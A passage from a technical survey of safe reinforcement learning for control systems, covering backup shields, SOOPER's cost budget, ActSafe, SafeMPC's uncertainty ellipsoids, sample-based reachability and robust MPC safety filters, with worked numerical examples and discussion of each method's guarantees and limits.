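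An untrained network cannot make the system less safe. Inside a backup set, the hand-designed controller replaces the network, so a trajectory that enters the set stays in it. Outside the backup sets, the network's region includes only states from which it succeeds in simulation. A bad network therefore adds little or nothing to the union, and the hand-designed regions remain available.

The backup network's reward for a simulated trajectory is roughly the smallest safety margin along it, including how far inside a backup set it ends. The safety check already simulates these trajectories, so using them as training data requires no extra simulation. A second network can learn the actual task at the same time. It leads the system towards states that matter for the task, so the backup network trains mostly around those states. RLBUS also intervenes more gently than model predictive shielding,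 because it can search for a safe input close to the learner's instead of only choosing between two policies.

Rabiee and Safari tested RLBUS on a simulated pendulum with one backup set near upright and another near horizontal. The task reward was highest at rest 0.8 radians from upright, a state outside the safe regions of both hand-designed controllers. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, repeatedly broke the constraints when used alone. With the two hand-designed controllers as backups, it never broke them but could not reach the highest-reward state. With RLBUS, it also never broke them, and it earned more reward because the safe region grew to include that state. The test involved only two state variables, and the method still needs an exact model of the dynamics.

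### A safety budget for uncertain systems

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), an algorithm that learns the dynamics from data and allows for Gaussian noise at every step. Its initial safe controller is a cautious policy trained on recorded data or in a simulator.

SOOPER limits expected cost, a weaker form of safety than the two shields provide. Each step has a safety cost c, for example 1 whenever a robot is in a hazard zone. The expected discounted total over an episode, E[Σ γᵗc], must not exceed a budget d.

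To decide whether the learner may act, SOOPER estimates what the cautious policy would cost if it took over immediately afterwards. The safest estimate would use the worst dynamics still consistent with the data, but finding them is intractable. SOOPER instead simulates its average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

Q(x, u) = E[Σ γᵏ·(c(xₖ, uₖ) + κ·‖σₙ(xₖ, uₖ)‖)].

The simulation starts at state x with the learning input u and follows the cautious policy from then on. If κ is large enough and the model is calibrated, Q is at least as high as the true expected cost. At step t, SOOPER applies the learning input only if

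cost so far + γᵗ·Q(x(t), u) < d.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has accumulated a cost of 4 so far. If the pessimistic remaining cost, discounted to the start of the episode, is 7, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over. If the remaining cost is 5, the total is 9 and the learning input is applied. More data could also reverse the first decision. If the 7 consists of an expected cost of 5 and an uncertainty penalty of 2, and new measurements cut the penalty to 0.5, the total falls to 9.5 and the same input is applied.

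The value of κ that the theory prescribes is

κ = C·γ/(1 − γ)·(1 + √q)·β/s,

where q is the number of state variables, s the standard deviation of the noise and C a bound that is at least the highest possible cost per step. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, q = 4, β = 2 and s = 0.1, κ is about 5,900. A model uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the cost of every simulated step. When the experimenters varied κ in a cart-and-pole task, higher values made the agent keep to the budget more reliably, and lower values gave better performance.

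### Training in a model where episodes end early

SOOPER trains the learner's policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated episode ends as soon as the switching rule would switch to the cautious policy. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the total reward the cautious policy would have collected from that point on.

If that estimate is 20, the learner gains by finding a route that earns 35 within the budget, but it does better to hand over if the best such route earns only 15. The safety constraint becomes part of an ordinary reward-maximisation problem, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve. When the experimenters removed the early endings, the agent still incurred high costs in the cart-and-pole and race-car tasks, because it had not learned in training that the cautious policy would interrupt it.

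The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from those states shrink the penalty in Q, so the cautious policy takes over less often. The bonus therefore helps the learner find better behaviour and widens the range of policies that the rule allows.

### What SOOPER's theorems guarantee

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. The argument resembles Bastani's induction. Before each learning input, the rule checks that switching to the cautious policy immediately afterwards would still keep the expected cost within the budget.

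This argument has a gap when the dynamics are noisy. Suppose again that the budget is 10, and that an input is equally likely to lead to a state where the cautious policy will cost 12 or one where it will cost 6. The average is 9, so the rule allows the input. The cautious policy takes over after the bad outcome and costs 12, but after the good outcome the learner may continue and bring the total to 9.9. The overall average is then 10.95, which exceeds the budget. The published proof bounds the cost of a handover by averaging over both outcomes, but the handover happens only after the bad one. The excess is at most the amount by which one step of noise can raise the expected total, so it should be small when a single step changes little.

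Even without this gap, a bound on expected discounted cost is much weaker than a guarantee that the system never crosses a boundary. The rule keeps an episode's actual discounted cost within the budget if the cautious policy never takes over, but after a handover it limits only the average. A budget of zero would forbid violations, but Gaussian noise is unbounded, so in most systems no policy could meet that budget.

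Discounting weakens the bound further. With γ = 0.99, a cost incurred after 500 steps, or just over eight seconds for a machine controlled 60 times a second, counts for less than 1% of its value. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* names constraints that hold with high probability at particular states as an open problem.

The second theorem concerns *regret*, the reward that the learner loses compared with the best policy that meets the budget. Over N episodes, the total regret grows at most in proportion to

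Γ^(7/2)·√N,

where Γ is again the information capacity, here for about N·log N measurements. If Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), the average regret per episode tends to zero. Ignoring Γ, a hundred times as many episodes would give only ten times the total regret.

The regret comes partly from planning with an imperfect model and partly from needless handovers, when the rule would interrupt even the best policy because the model is still uncertain. These handovers become rarer as the uncertainty shrinks, provided the best policy stays some distance below the budget.

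The proof also requires the cautious policy to vary its inputs randomly, so that its data provide information about inputs the best policy would choose. The resulting bound contains the factor exp(D²/2v²), where D is the largest distance between two inputs and v is the standard deviation of the random variation. If a car's steering and throttle both range from −1 to 1 and v = 0.5, this factor is about nine million. The theorem therefore gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes.

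Convergence to the best policy depends on another strong condition, that the cautious policy is at least as safe as the best policy from every state. If it is less safe from some state, SOOPER converges to the best policy that can always hand over to the cautious one without exceeding the safety limit. For example, a cautious driving policy that brakes late could permanently keep the learner away from obstacles that a better driver could pass safely.

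### Results in simulation and on a race car

The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO and Primal-Dual on five simulated tasks, repeating each run with five random seeds. Like SOOPER, SAILR falls back on a backup policy. CRPO and Primal-Dual are common methods for problems with a cost budget, but they do not guarantee safety during learning. All four algorithms started from the same cautious policy, which came from a simulator with different dynamics from the test system. For the race car, for example, the training model left out the forces between tyres and ground.

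SOOPER's measured undiscounted cost, averaged over 128 trajectories at a time, stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five tasks. On each task, no other algorithm that met the constraints clearly outperformed SOOPER. It also stayed within the budget when random disturbances of up to 0.25 changed inputs that ranged from −1 to 1, even though the cautious policies had trained without them. SOOPER also learned to swing up a pole from camera images and came close to the best possible performance.

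In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car receiving 60 commands a second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled its reward while keeping the average cost within the budget. The cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tyre gently and still stay within the budget.

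These results do not test the theorem's calibration assumption directly. The experiments used the disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks as the uncertainty σ. Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. The estimates were reportedly reliable in practice, but the proof needs error bounds that hold everywhere.

### Expanding a set of policies instead

ActSafe, by As and colleagues in the same research group, also limits expected cost but does not switch controllers during an episode. It assumes an initial set of policies that all meet the budget. Before each episode, the algorithm picks one policy from its current safe set and runs it to the end.

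To enlarge the set, ActSafe first computes the highest cost P(π′) that a safe policy π′ could have under any dynamics consistent with the data. It then adds a new policy π if

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D limits how much the cost can rise because π chooses different inputs. If P(π′) is 8 and the budget is 10, D may be at most 2. The theoretical D is extremely cautious. In an episode of 100 steps with costs of up to 1 per step, even ignoring part of D, the new inputs may shift each next state by only about 0.02% of the standard deviation of the noise. The practical version drops D and directly accepts any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

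For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe ignores the task and chooses the safe policies expected to reveal most about the dynamics. It then maximises reward. Its theorem guarantees safety in every episode and, after enough exploration, a policy that is nearly optimal among those the learner can reach safely from the initial set. The required amount of exploration contains the factor T⁶, where T is the episode length. The theorem does not limit how badly the agent may perform while exploring, whereas SOOPER's regret bound covers every episode.

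On a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole, ActSafe with a Gaussian process incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that ignored model uncertainty incurred costs, though it later achieved a higher reward. In tasks with camera images, ActSafe greatly reduced violations compared with earlier algorithms. But those experiments began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which the agent was not penalised for unsafe behaviour, rather than with a safe set. As and colleagues explain that a neural network with random initial weights cannot keep the system safe without other prior knowledge. They suggest that an operator could supervise this warm-up in a controlled setting.

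### How can anyone know that the initial controller is safe?

The image experiments show a problem that all these methods share. A controller obtained from a simulator or old data is safe on the real machine only if something connects that simulator or data to the machine.

When the cautious policy is trained in a simulator, SOOPER's theory assumes a known limit on the mismatch between the simulator and the real machine at every state and input. The policy must then meet the budget for every system within that limit. But an engineer can measure the mismatch only where the machine has already been, and has to rely on physical knowledge elsewhere. In simulated tests, SOOPER approximated this requirement by *domain randomisation*. It trained the cautious policy on many versions of the simulator, for instance with different pole lengths, and raised the cost wherever the versions predicted different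 next states. This makes the policy careful about the properties the engineer thought to vary, but an effect missing from every version adds no caution. The simulated race car's success in staying within its budget despite the missing tyre forces is encouraging. However, one case does not establish a limit on the mismatch for other machines.

Recorded data come from the real system, so they avoid this mismatch, but someone must have collected them safely. For one simulated task, the experimenters trained a cautious policy from two million recorded steps by penalising behaviour outside the data. For the real car, they used 25,000 steps collected by running the policy from the simulator, so they still needed an initial safe controller. In industry, human operators or an existing control system may already have produced such data.

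An engineer can also test the finished policy. If it completes 300 independent runs without a violation, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs would contain one. But the tests put the machine at risk and cover only the usual starting conditions. During learning, the cautious policy takes over wherever the learner has taken the system, perhaps at high speed and close to an obstacle, and no number of successful tests from the usual starting conditions shows that it can recover from there.

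Model predictive shielding and SOOPER both use a model to decide whether the learner can switch to the safe controller in time. If the controller performs poorly in some states, the model can predict the failure, and the learner can hand over control before the system reaches those states. This does not help if the model is wrong. For example, if a simulator overestimates a car's grip, a cautious policy trained in it may brake too late, and a switching rule based on the same simulator will not detect the problem. SOOPER can correct its model with new data, but its guarantee requires the real dynamics to lie within the assumed limits from the start.

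Stopping is safe for many machines, so a simple braking controller can serve as the fallback. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal half the size of the one it had trained on. Falling back on a hand-written braking policy kept the robot within its budget, but it learned more slowly than with SOOPER's trained cautious policy, which also guided it towards the goal. Two versions that used a cautious policy only as a fallback and learned the task from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes. An engineer could therefore keep the braking policy as the fallback and use the trained policy only as a starting point, though the robot would learn more slowly.

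## How can planning guarantee a way back to the safe controller?

Model predictive shielding and SOOPER reject a learning input if one fixed policy could not safely take over afterwards, even if some other sequence of inputs would keep the system safe. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) introduced SafeMPC, which searches for such a sequence at every step. The planner chooses the exploratory input itself, but only if it has also found inputs that would then return the system to a region where a given safe controller works. In 2019, Koller and colleagues extended the method from pure exploration to reinforcement learning tasks.

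The system is deterministic, with dynamics f = h + g, and the statistical model of the unknown part g must be calibrated. The limits on states and inputs are linear inequalities, so the allowed states form a polytope, a region with flat sides. The safe region is a smaller polytope inside it. For a car on a motorway, the safe controller could be a simple one that holds the car near the centre of its lane at low speed. The 2018 version required that the system never leave the safe region under the safe controller. The 2019 version relaxed this condition.

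### Carrying uncertainty forward

With an uncertain model, a planned input leads to a set of possible next states, and the prediction for the following step has to start from that whole set. The exact set is intractable to compute, so SafeMPC encloses it in an ellipsoid

E(p, Q) = {x : (x − p)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − p) ≤ 1},

where p is the centre and the matrix Q gives the size and orientation. Three operations turn the ellipsoid for one step into the ellipsoid for the next.

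1. **Linearise.** Replace h by its linear approximation around the centre p and the planned input u, and add the model's prediction μ(p, u). A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid. The new one has its centre at h(p, u) + μ(p, u) and the shape matrix AQAᵀ, where A contains the derivatives of h with respect to the state.
2. **Bound the error.** Let l be the largest distance from the centre to the edge of the old ellipsoid. Each variable of the true next state then differs from the approximation by at most β·σ(p, u) + L_g·l + ½·L_∇h·l². Here β·σ is the model's uncertainty at the centre, L_g·l allows for changes in g between the centre and the edge, and the last term allows for the curvature of h.
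3. **Add and enclose.** These errors form a box, which SafeMPC encloses in a second ellipsoid. It then has to add every point of one ellipsoid to every point of the other. The result is generally not an ellipsoid, but one with shape matrix (1 + 1/c)·Q₁ + (1 + c)·Q₂ contains it for any c > 0. Choosing c = √(tr Q₁ / tr Q₂) minimises the sum of the squared semi-axes.

Each enclosure may add states that the system cannot reach, so the prediction can be too large but not too small. Repeating the three operations gives a chain of ellipsoids that contains the true trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the planner evaluates σ at each planned state and input, the ellipsoids stay small where the learner has data and grow quickly elsewhere.

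As an example, take a system with one state variable and h(x, u) = 1.2x + u, which has no curvature. Suppose that β·σ is 0.05 everywhere and that g changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. In one dimension the ellipsoid is an interval, and its half-width r grows at each step to

1.2r + 0.1r + 0.05.

Starting from a known state, r is 0.05 after one step, 0.20 after three and 0.45 after five.

### Planning to correct errors

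This calculation assumes that the system will follow a fixed list of inputs however far it drifts from the prediction. In reality the controller will measure the state at each step and can correct the drift. SafeMPC therefore plans a feedback rule for each step,

u = k + K(x − p),

where k is the planned input and the gain K determines the correction when the state x differs from the predicted centre p. In the linear part of the prediction, A becomes A + BK, where B contains the derivatives of h with respect to the input.

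With K = −0.7, the factor 1.2 in the example falls to 0.5. The corrections also make the input uncertain, and g depends on the input, so the term 0.1r rises to about 0.12r. Each step now changes the half-width from r to 0.62r + 0.05. After five steps it is 0.12 instead of 0.45, and it never exceeds 0.14, however long the plan is.

The corrections use up part of the available input. At a half-width of 0.12 they can reach 0.7 × 0.12 ≈ 0.08 in either direction, so if the input limit is 1, the planned input k must stay within about 0.92. State limits need a similar margin. An ellipsoid satisfies a limit aᵀx ≤ b exactly when

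aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b.

The square root is the distance the centre must keep from the limit. This margin grows with the uncertainty, and imposing it is called constraint tightening. Koller and colleagues fixed the gains K in advance because optimising them together with k was numerically difficult.

The 2019 paper adds a prediction that is often tighter because it linearises the learned mean μ as well as h. If g rises steadily with x in the data, the predicted ellipsoid accounts for that slope instead of growing to cover it as an error. This replaces the term L_g·l with β·L_σ·l and a term for the curvature of μ. The engineer had to assume a value for L_g because g is unknown, but a computer can estimate the new constants from the known functions h, μ and σ.

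### The planning problem and its fallback

At each step, SafeMPC looks for T feedback rules and the ellipsoids R₁, …, R_T that they produce, such that

- the ellipsoids R₁, …, R_{T−1} satisfy the state constraints,
- every input that the rules could generate satisfies the input constraints, and
- R_T lies entirely inside the safe region.

Among the plans that meet these conditions, the learner picks the one with the best objective value. For pure exploration, this is the plan whose first step goes where the model is most uncertain. The learner applies the plan's first input, updates the model with the result and plans again.

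The new planning problem may have no solution. The previous plan ended in the safe region, but a plan that starts one step later has to end there one step later too. Koller and colleagues could not prove recursive feasibility because the dynamics are nonlinear and the safe region need not be invariant. Instead, if the planner finds no new plan, the learner follows the rest of the last plan it found and then switches to the safe controller.

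Suppose T = 4 and the planner finds a plan at step 10, with rules for steps 10 to 13. If planning fails at steps 11, 12 and 13, the learner keeps following the old plan, and the safe controller takes over at step 14. If planning succeeds at step 12, the new plan replaces what remains of the old one. The learner also falls back on the old plan, and then on the safe controller, when a new plan exists but the optimisation software fails to find it, which can happen with nonlinear problems. Such a failure may hurt performance but not safety.

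The safety proof shows by induction that the learner still has a backup plan after every input if the model's error bounds hold. These bounds hold at all steps simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

At the start, the system is in the safe region, where the safe controller can serve as the backup plan. Suppose a backup plan exists at some later step. If the planner finds a new plan, the learner applies its first input, and the rest of the new plan leads from the next state into the safe region. Otherwise, the learner applies the next input of the existing backup plan. The error bounds guarantee that the true state is inside its predicted ellipsoid, so the remaining inputs still lead through the remaining ellipsoids into the safe region. Once no inputs remain, the safe controller keeps the system within its constraints forever.

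Bastani's proof for model predictive shielding has the same structure but requires exactly known dynamics. Here, an old plan remains valid after the model changes because the calibration assumption covers every version of the model. However, the proof here assumes that the learner knows the exact state when it plans. With noisy measurements, the first ellipsoid would have to be large enough to contain the true state.

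### Two plans with the same first input

The safety plan is poorly suited to judging how well an input serves the task, because its ellipsoids describe the worst case while the learner is meant to minimise expected cost. Safety and task performance also need different planning horizons. A racing driver can plan an emergency stop over a short distance, but has to look much further ahead to see how steering into a bend will affect the speed after it.

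SafeMPC therefore makes a second plan, usually a longer one, for performance. This plan predicts a probability distribution over future states using a standard approximation that has no guarantee. The planner optimises both plans together and requires them to share their first input. The learner applies the input with the best predicted performance among those that still allow a return to safety. Errors in the performance plan cannot cause a violation, because the learner applies only the shared input and the safety plan provides a way back from there.

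Koller and colleagues rejected the simpler design of optimising performance first and then applying the nearest safe input, because an input close to the best one may still be useless for the task.

The performance objective can also encourage exploration. Koller and colleagues used the cost 1 − exp(−½d²), where d is a scaled distance to the goal. Far from the goal, this cost is almost constant at 1. A plan with an uncertain outcome has some chance of ending near the goal, so its expected cost is lower than that of a plan certain to stay far away. Near the goal, the cost behaves like a squared distance, so uncertainty raises the expected cost.

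### Results on two simulated systems

In the first experiment, SafeMPC's only task was to explore the dynamics of a simulated inverted pendulum. The prior model h had the same errors as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum test, and the Gaussian process started with 25 measurements from the safe region. The experimenters set no explicit limit on the angle, because the requirement to end in the safe region already kept the pendulum from falling. They judged success by how much information the measurements gave about g.

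When the experimenters could reset the pendulum to any state that had a return plan, the learner gathered the most information with four-step plans. With one-step plans, it could go only one step outside the safe region and soon stopped learning. Five-step plans made it too cautious, because the final ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside the safe region. Shorter plans yielded more information at first, but longer ones overtook them once the model had improved, so Koller and colleagues suggest adjusting the length during operation.

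A four-step safety horizon also worked best over 200 steps without resets. Adding a five-step performance plan increased the information gained for every safety horizon longer than one step.

In the second experiment, a simulated cart had to travel 4.6 metres along a rail while balancing a pole. The rail ended only 0.4 metres beyond the goal, and the pole had to stay above the horizontal. The learner started with no data and improved its model after each episode of 50 steps. Koller and colleagues compared SafeMPC, using a two-step return plan, with a planner that had no return plan and enforced the limits only through approximate probabilities. They ran each setting for eight episodes and repeated this six times.

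| Performance horizon | Failures without return plan | Final cost without return plan | Failures with SafeMPC | Final cost with SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

A horizon of five steps was too short for the planner without a return plan to account for the later consequences of its inputs. This planner failed more often at 15 steps than at 10, which Koller and colleagues attribute to optimisation problems that it could not solve. SafeMPC would have used its fallback in those cases.

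SafeMPC never failed, but it needed the longest performance plan to do the task well. With 15 steps, its cost was about 7% higher than the other planner's, though the comparison favours the other planner because costs were averaged over successful runs only. With no performance plan, SafeMPC found no reasonable strategy. Longer return plans of three or four steps made performance fluctuate between episodes, possibly because they allowed more aggressive manoeuvres from which the cart then had to recover.

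None of the 48 runs failed, which is strong evidence that the return plan helped, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 6%. The theorem does not strictly cover these runs, because the experimenters fixed β at 2, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did. They also limited the Gaussian process to 150 data points to keep the computation manageable.

### The safe controller came from the true dynamics

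The learner in these simulations did not know the true dynamics, but its designers used them to choose the safe controller or the safe region. In both 2019 experiments, the safe controller was an LQR computed from the true equations, linearised around the upright position. For the 2018 pendulum experiment, Koller and colleagues computed the LQR from the inaccurate model h, but they chose the safe region as a conservative part of that controller's true region of attraction, which they needed the simulator's equations to compute.

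The experiments are still a valid test of the planning method, since the theory takes a safe controller and its region as given. But they leave out finding that region, which is one of the hardest parts of using SafeMPC on a real machine. If the assumed safe region includes states from which the controller fails, a plan can satisfy every condition and still end in a crash. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable region is difficult to find for general systems, and suggest fitting a polytope inside a region of attraction estimated by other methods. The 2017 algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues certifies such regions from data, but its grid limits it to small systems.

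### Sampling whole models instead of adding up errors

SafeMPC's ellipsoids are often much larger than necessary because the method treats the model error at each step as unrelated to the errors at other steps, even though the unknown function g is the same throughout. Suppose a car turns by up to 10% more or less than the model predicts, and a plan steers it 20° left and then 20° right. If the car turns 10% too far, it does so both times and ends up pointing in its original direction. A step-by-step bound must also allow for a left turn of 22° followed by a right turn of 18°, which would leave the car 4° off course.

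Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, avoid this by drawing complete functions from the Gaussian process. Each sample is one possible version of g, and the planner uses the same version for every step of a simulated trajectory. It looks for one input sequence that is safe under all the samples.

This works only if at least one sample is close to the truth. Prajapat and colleagues prove that a single random sample lies within ε of g at every state and input with probability at least

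q = exp(−(C + φ(ε))).

Here C bounds how much g can differ from the model's mean prediction, given the data and an assumed limit on the complexity of g. The function φ(ε) reflects how rarely a random function from the Gaussian process stays within ε of zero everywhere. The probability that N independent samples all miss is at most (1 − q)ᴺ. If q is 1%, about 530 samples reduce this bound to 0.5%.

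Nobody knows which sample is the close one, so the plan must be safe for all of them. The planner leaves a margin around each simulated trajectory for the remaining error ε and bounded noise. This margin still grows from step to step, but it starts from a much smaller error than SafeMPC's.

Unlike SafeMPC, the method is also recursively feasible. With probability at least 1 − δ, a solution exists at every step. After each step, the planner discards the samples whose predictions have shifted too far from their previous ones. The permitted shift is large enough that the sample close to g is always kept. For the remaining samples, the rest of the old plan still satisfies the constraints, and one more input keeps the system in the terminal safe set. This set must be invariant under all the samples, which is a stronger requirement than SafeMPC's.

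Prajapat and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction on a simulated car making an evasive lane change that lasted 51 steps, or about three seconds. SafeMPC's ellipsoids grew exponentially and were extremely conservative within 14 steps. For longer plans, they became too large to compute. The sampled predictions covered the whole manoeuvre, and with enough samples they were tight enough to show that the car would stay on the track. The largest test used 20 million samples.

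The number of samples required rises very quickly as ε shrinks, and for some common covariance functions it rises exponentially in a power of 1/ε. On a simulated pendulum, 70 samples were enough for a 99.9% guarantee, and the pendulum reached the upright position without violating a constraint. But one iteration of the optimisation took about 105 milliseconds on a graphics processor, seven times the 15-millisecond control step. The experimenters also estimated q by simulation, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. The Gaussian process used a fixed set of earlier measurements, and the system learned during operation only by discarding samples.

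### Guaranteeing that the learner explores enough

A guaranteed way back at every step does not ensure useful exploration. SafeMPC would satisfy its safety theorem even if it never left the safe region. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) proved that a planner can, in finite time, explore everything within safe reach when the dynamics are known but the constraints are not, as when a robot's motion model is known but the locations of obstacles are not.

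The unknown constraint is q(x) ≥ 0, and a Gaussian process gives lower and upper bounds l(x) and u(x) on q. The robot may enter only states where l(x) ≥ 0. It looks for a state that it can reach safely, from which it can return to a known safe set, and where u(x) − l(x) ≥ ε. It goes there, measures q and repeats.

The search has to end because each such measurement provides a minimum amount of information and the total is limited. After n measurements, the squared widths of the intervals at the measured states add up to at least n·ε². They cannot add up to more than C·β²·Γ, where Γ is again the information capacity and C depends only on the noise. Therefore

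n ≤ C·β²·Γ/ε².

When no suitable state remains, the robot knows q to within ε wherever it can safely go and return.

This argument allows the robot to take a measurement at any sufficiently uncertain state, so it can choose one that is convenient to reach, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues' exploration proof requires a measurement at the most uncertain state. The bound also does not depend on a grid. The practical algorithm, SageMPC, saves further time by exploring only the areas that matter for reaching the goal and by replanning as soon as it has new information. Prajapat and colleagues demonstrated it in simulation with a car model among unknown obstacles.

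SageMPC can steer to a chosen state because the dynamics are known. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, by Prajapat and colleagues, presents a reset-free method for unknown dynamics that gains information even when the system misses its target. Like SafeMPC, the method requires every plan to end in a safe set. The agent must be able to return but does not have to, because it can replan on the way.

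The theorem shows that, after finitely many updates, the agent can certify every policy that meets two conditions: the policy would satisfy every constraint with a margin of ε under the true dynamics, and the agent can reach it through a continuous series of safe changes. The agent may need a few extra steps to reach these policies' starting states within the safe set.

An agent with only one task doesn't need to learn the dynamics this thoroughly, so a second version of the algorithm explores only as far as near-optimal performance requires. Prajapat and colleagues tested it in simulations of car racing and of drone flight with aerodynamic effects, where it quickly approached the best performance while remaining safe. They also derived a lower bound on the number of measurements this learning problem requires. For one common covariance function, the number their method needs matches this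 bound up to logarithmic factors.

### Moving the planning between episodes

All these planners must solve an optimisation problem at every control step. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the same sampling idea to complete policies, so the heavy computation happens between episodes. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws M possible versions of the dynamics and searches for a policy whose expected cost stays below the budget d by a margin Δ in all of them. Its guarantee concerns the expected cost of an episode, as with SOOPER and ActSafe. SBSRL needs both an initial safe policy and a reset after each episode, and it does not plan a return to a safe region.

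SOOPER's exploration bonus needs careful tuning. SBSRL instead requires each policy to visit states whose total expected uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this requirement, the requirement has no effect. If no safe policy can meet it, the model is accurate enough for every safe policy, and exploration ends. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, exploration ends after finitely many episodes, and the final policy then performs within ε of the best policy reachable through a continuous series of safe policies that all stay a set distance below the budget.

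The theoretical margin is

Δ = ζ·√q·T²·C/s,

where ζ is the distance between the true dynamics and the closest sample, q the number of state variables, T the episode length, C the highest cost per step and s the standard deviation of the noise. For four state variables, 100 steps, costs of up to 1 and s = 0.1, Δ is 200,000 times ζ. To keep the margin down to 1, some sample would have to match the true dynamics to within 0.000005 everywhere, which could take an enormous number of samples.

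The simulations used only 30 samples, to match ActSafe's computation. To keep the comparison fair, the main experiments also resampled the model error at each step, which the theory does not cover. SBSRL still stayed within its cost budget throughout training on a pendulum and on a cart with a pole, while a version that used the model's average prediction exceeded the budget on both. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five episodes.

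On the race-car task from SOOPER's hardware test, SBSRL used five neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the theorems do not apply. The networks first learned from 25,000 recorded steps of a safe but mediocre policy. Over 75 episodes, repeated three times, SBSRL earned more reward than that policy and kept the average cost within the budget. The version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs.

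## How does a robust MPC filter correct an unsafe input?

SafeMPC plans its own exploratory inputs, which ties the learner to one kind of planner. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, separated proposing inputs from keeping them safe. Any learning algorithm may propose an input, and a robust MPC problem then finds the input closest to it that has a backup plan. The learner can pursue goals that no planner could optimise directly, such as a score that can be measured only by running the machine. A person can also propose the inputs, as a driver does in a car with electronic stability control.

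The method applies to linear systems with a disturbance,

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k).

The engineer knows A, B and a bounded set W that contains every disturbance w(k). Linear inequalities limit the states and inputs. W can also cover model error, so a mildly nonlinear machine meets these assumptions if the linear model's error stays inside W at every permitted state and input.

### Building the tube

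The planner first ignores the disturbance and works with a *nominal* trajectory, z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bv(k). As in SafeMPC, the controller corrects the error e = x − z between the real and the planned state:

u = v + K(x − z).

Subtracting the nominal dynamics from the real ones gives

e(k+1) = (A + BK)·e(k) + w(k).

The planned input v has dropped out, so the error dynamics are the same for every plan. The designer can therefore compute, once and in advance, a set Ω that the error can never leave. If e is in Ω now, it will be in Ω at the next step for every disturbance in W. Placing a copy of Ω around each nominal state produces the tube. This tube has a fixed width, whereas SafeMPC has to recompute its ellipsoids for every plan, and they can grow from step to step.

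Constraint tightening works as in SafeMPC, leaving room for Ω in the state limits and for the largest correction Ke in the input limits.

An example is the one-state system x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), where |w| ≤ 0.1, |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.5. With K = −1, the correction cancels the old error and leaves only the latest disturbance, e(k+1) = w(k), so Ω is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. The tightened limits are |z| ≤ 0.9 and |v| ≤ 0.4.

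### Finding the nearest safe input

At each step, the filter receives the measured state x and the learning input. It searches for a nominal plan z₀, …, z_N with inputs v₀, …, v_{N−1} that meets these conditions:

- The plan follows the nominal dynamics and satisfies the tightened constraints.
- The tube around the final state z_N lies inside the terminal safe set.
- The measured state lies in the tube at the start, so x − z₀ is in Ω.

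Each plan that meets the conditions gives an input v₀ + K(x − z₀). The filter applies the one closest to the learning input.

The plan can start near the measured state instead of exactly at it. In the example, no nominal state may exceed 0.9. When the measured state is x = 1, the plan can start at 0.9, because the measured state is within 0.1 of it.

Suppose every nominal plan must end at 0, so the terminal safe set is Ω. The system is at x = 0.5, and the learner proposes the maximum input, 0.5. Since z₁ = z₀ + v₀, the applied input v₀ − (x − z₀) equals z₁ − 0.5. The filter therefore makes z₁ as large as it can, to bring the applied input as close as possible to the proposed one. But the rest of the plan must return from z₁ to 0 in steps of at most 0.4.

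| Horizon N | Largest possible z₁ | What limits z₁ | Applied input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | One step left to reach 0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Two steps left to reach 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 or more | 0.9 | Tightened state limit | 0.4 |

No filter could safely allow more than 0.4, because a disturbance of 0.1 would then push the state past 1. With a four-step horizon, the filter allows exactly 0.4. With a two-step horizon, it reverses the direction of the learning input although nothing dangerous was about to happen, and it is this conservative only because the horizon is short.

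### When the filter finds no new plan

As in SafeMPC, the terminal safe set need not be invariant, so the planning problem may be solvable at one step and unsolvable at the next. Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm uses the same fallback as SafeMPC, which gives three cases.

1. **The problem is solvable.** The filter applies the input it has found and stores the plan.
2. **The problem has recently become unsolvable.** The filter follows the last stored plan. After i steps without a new plan, it applies vᵢ + K(x − zᵢ).
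3. **The stored plan has run out.** The terminal controller takes over until the problem is solvable again.

If the system starts in the terminal safe set but the first problem has no solution, the algorithm goes straight to the third case.

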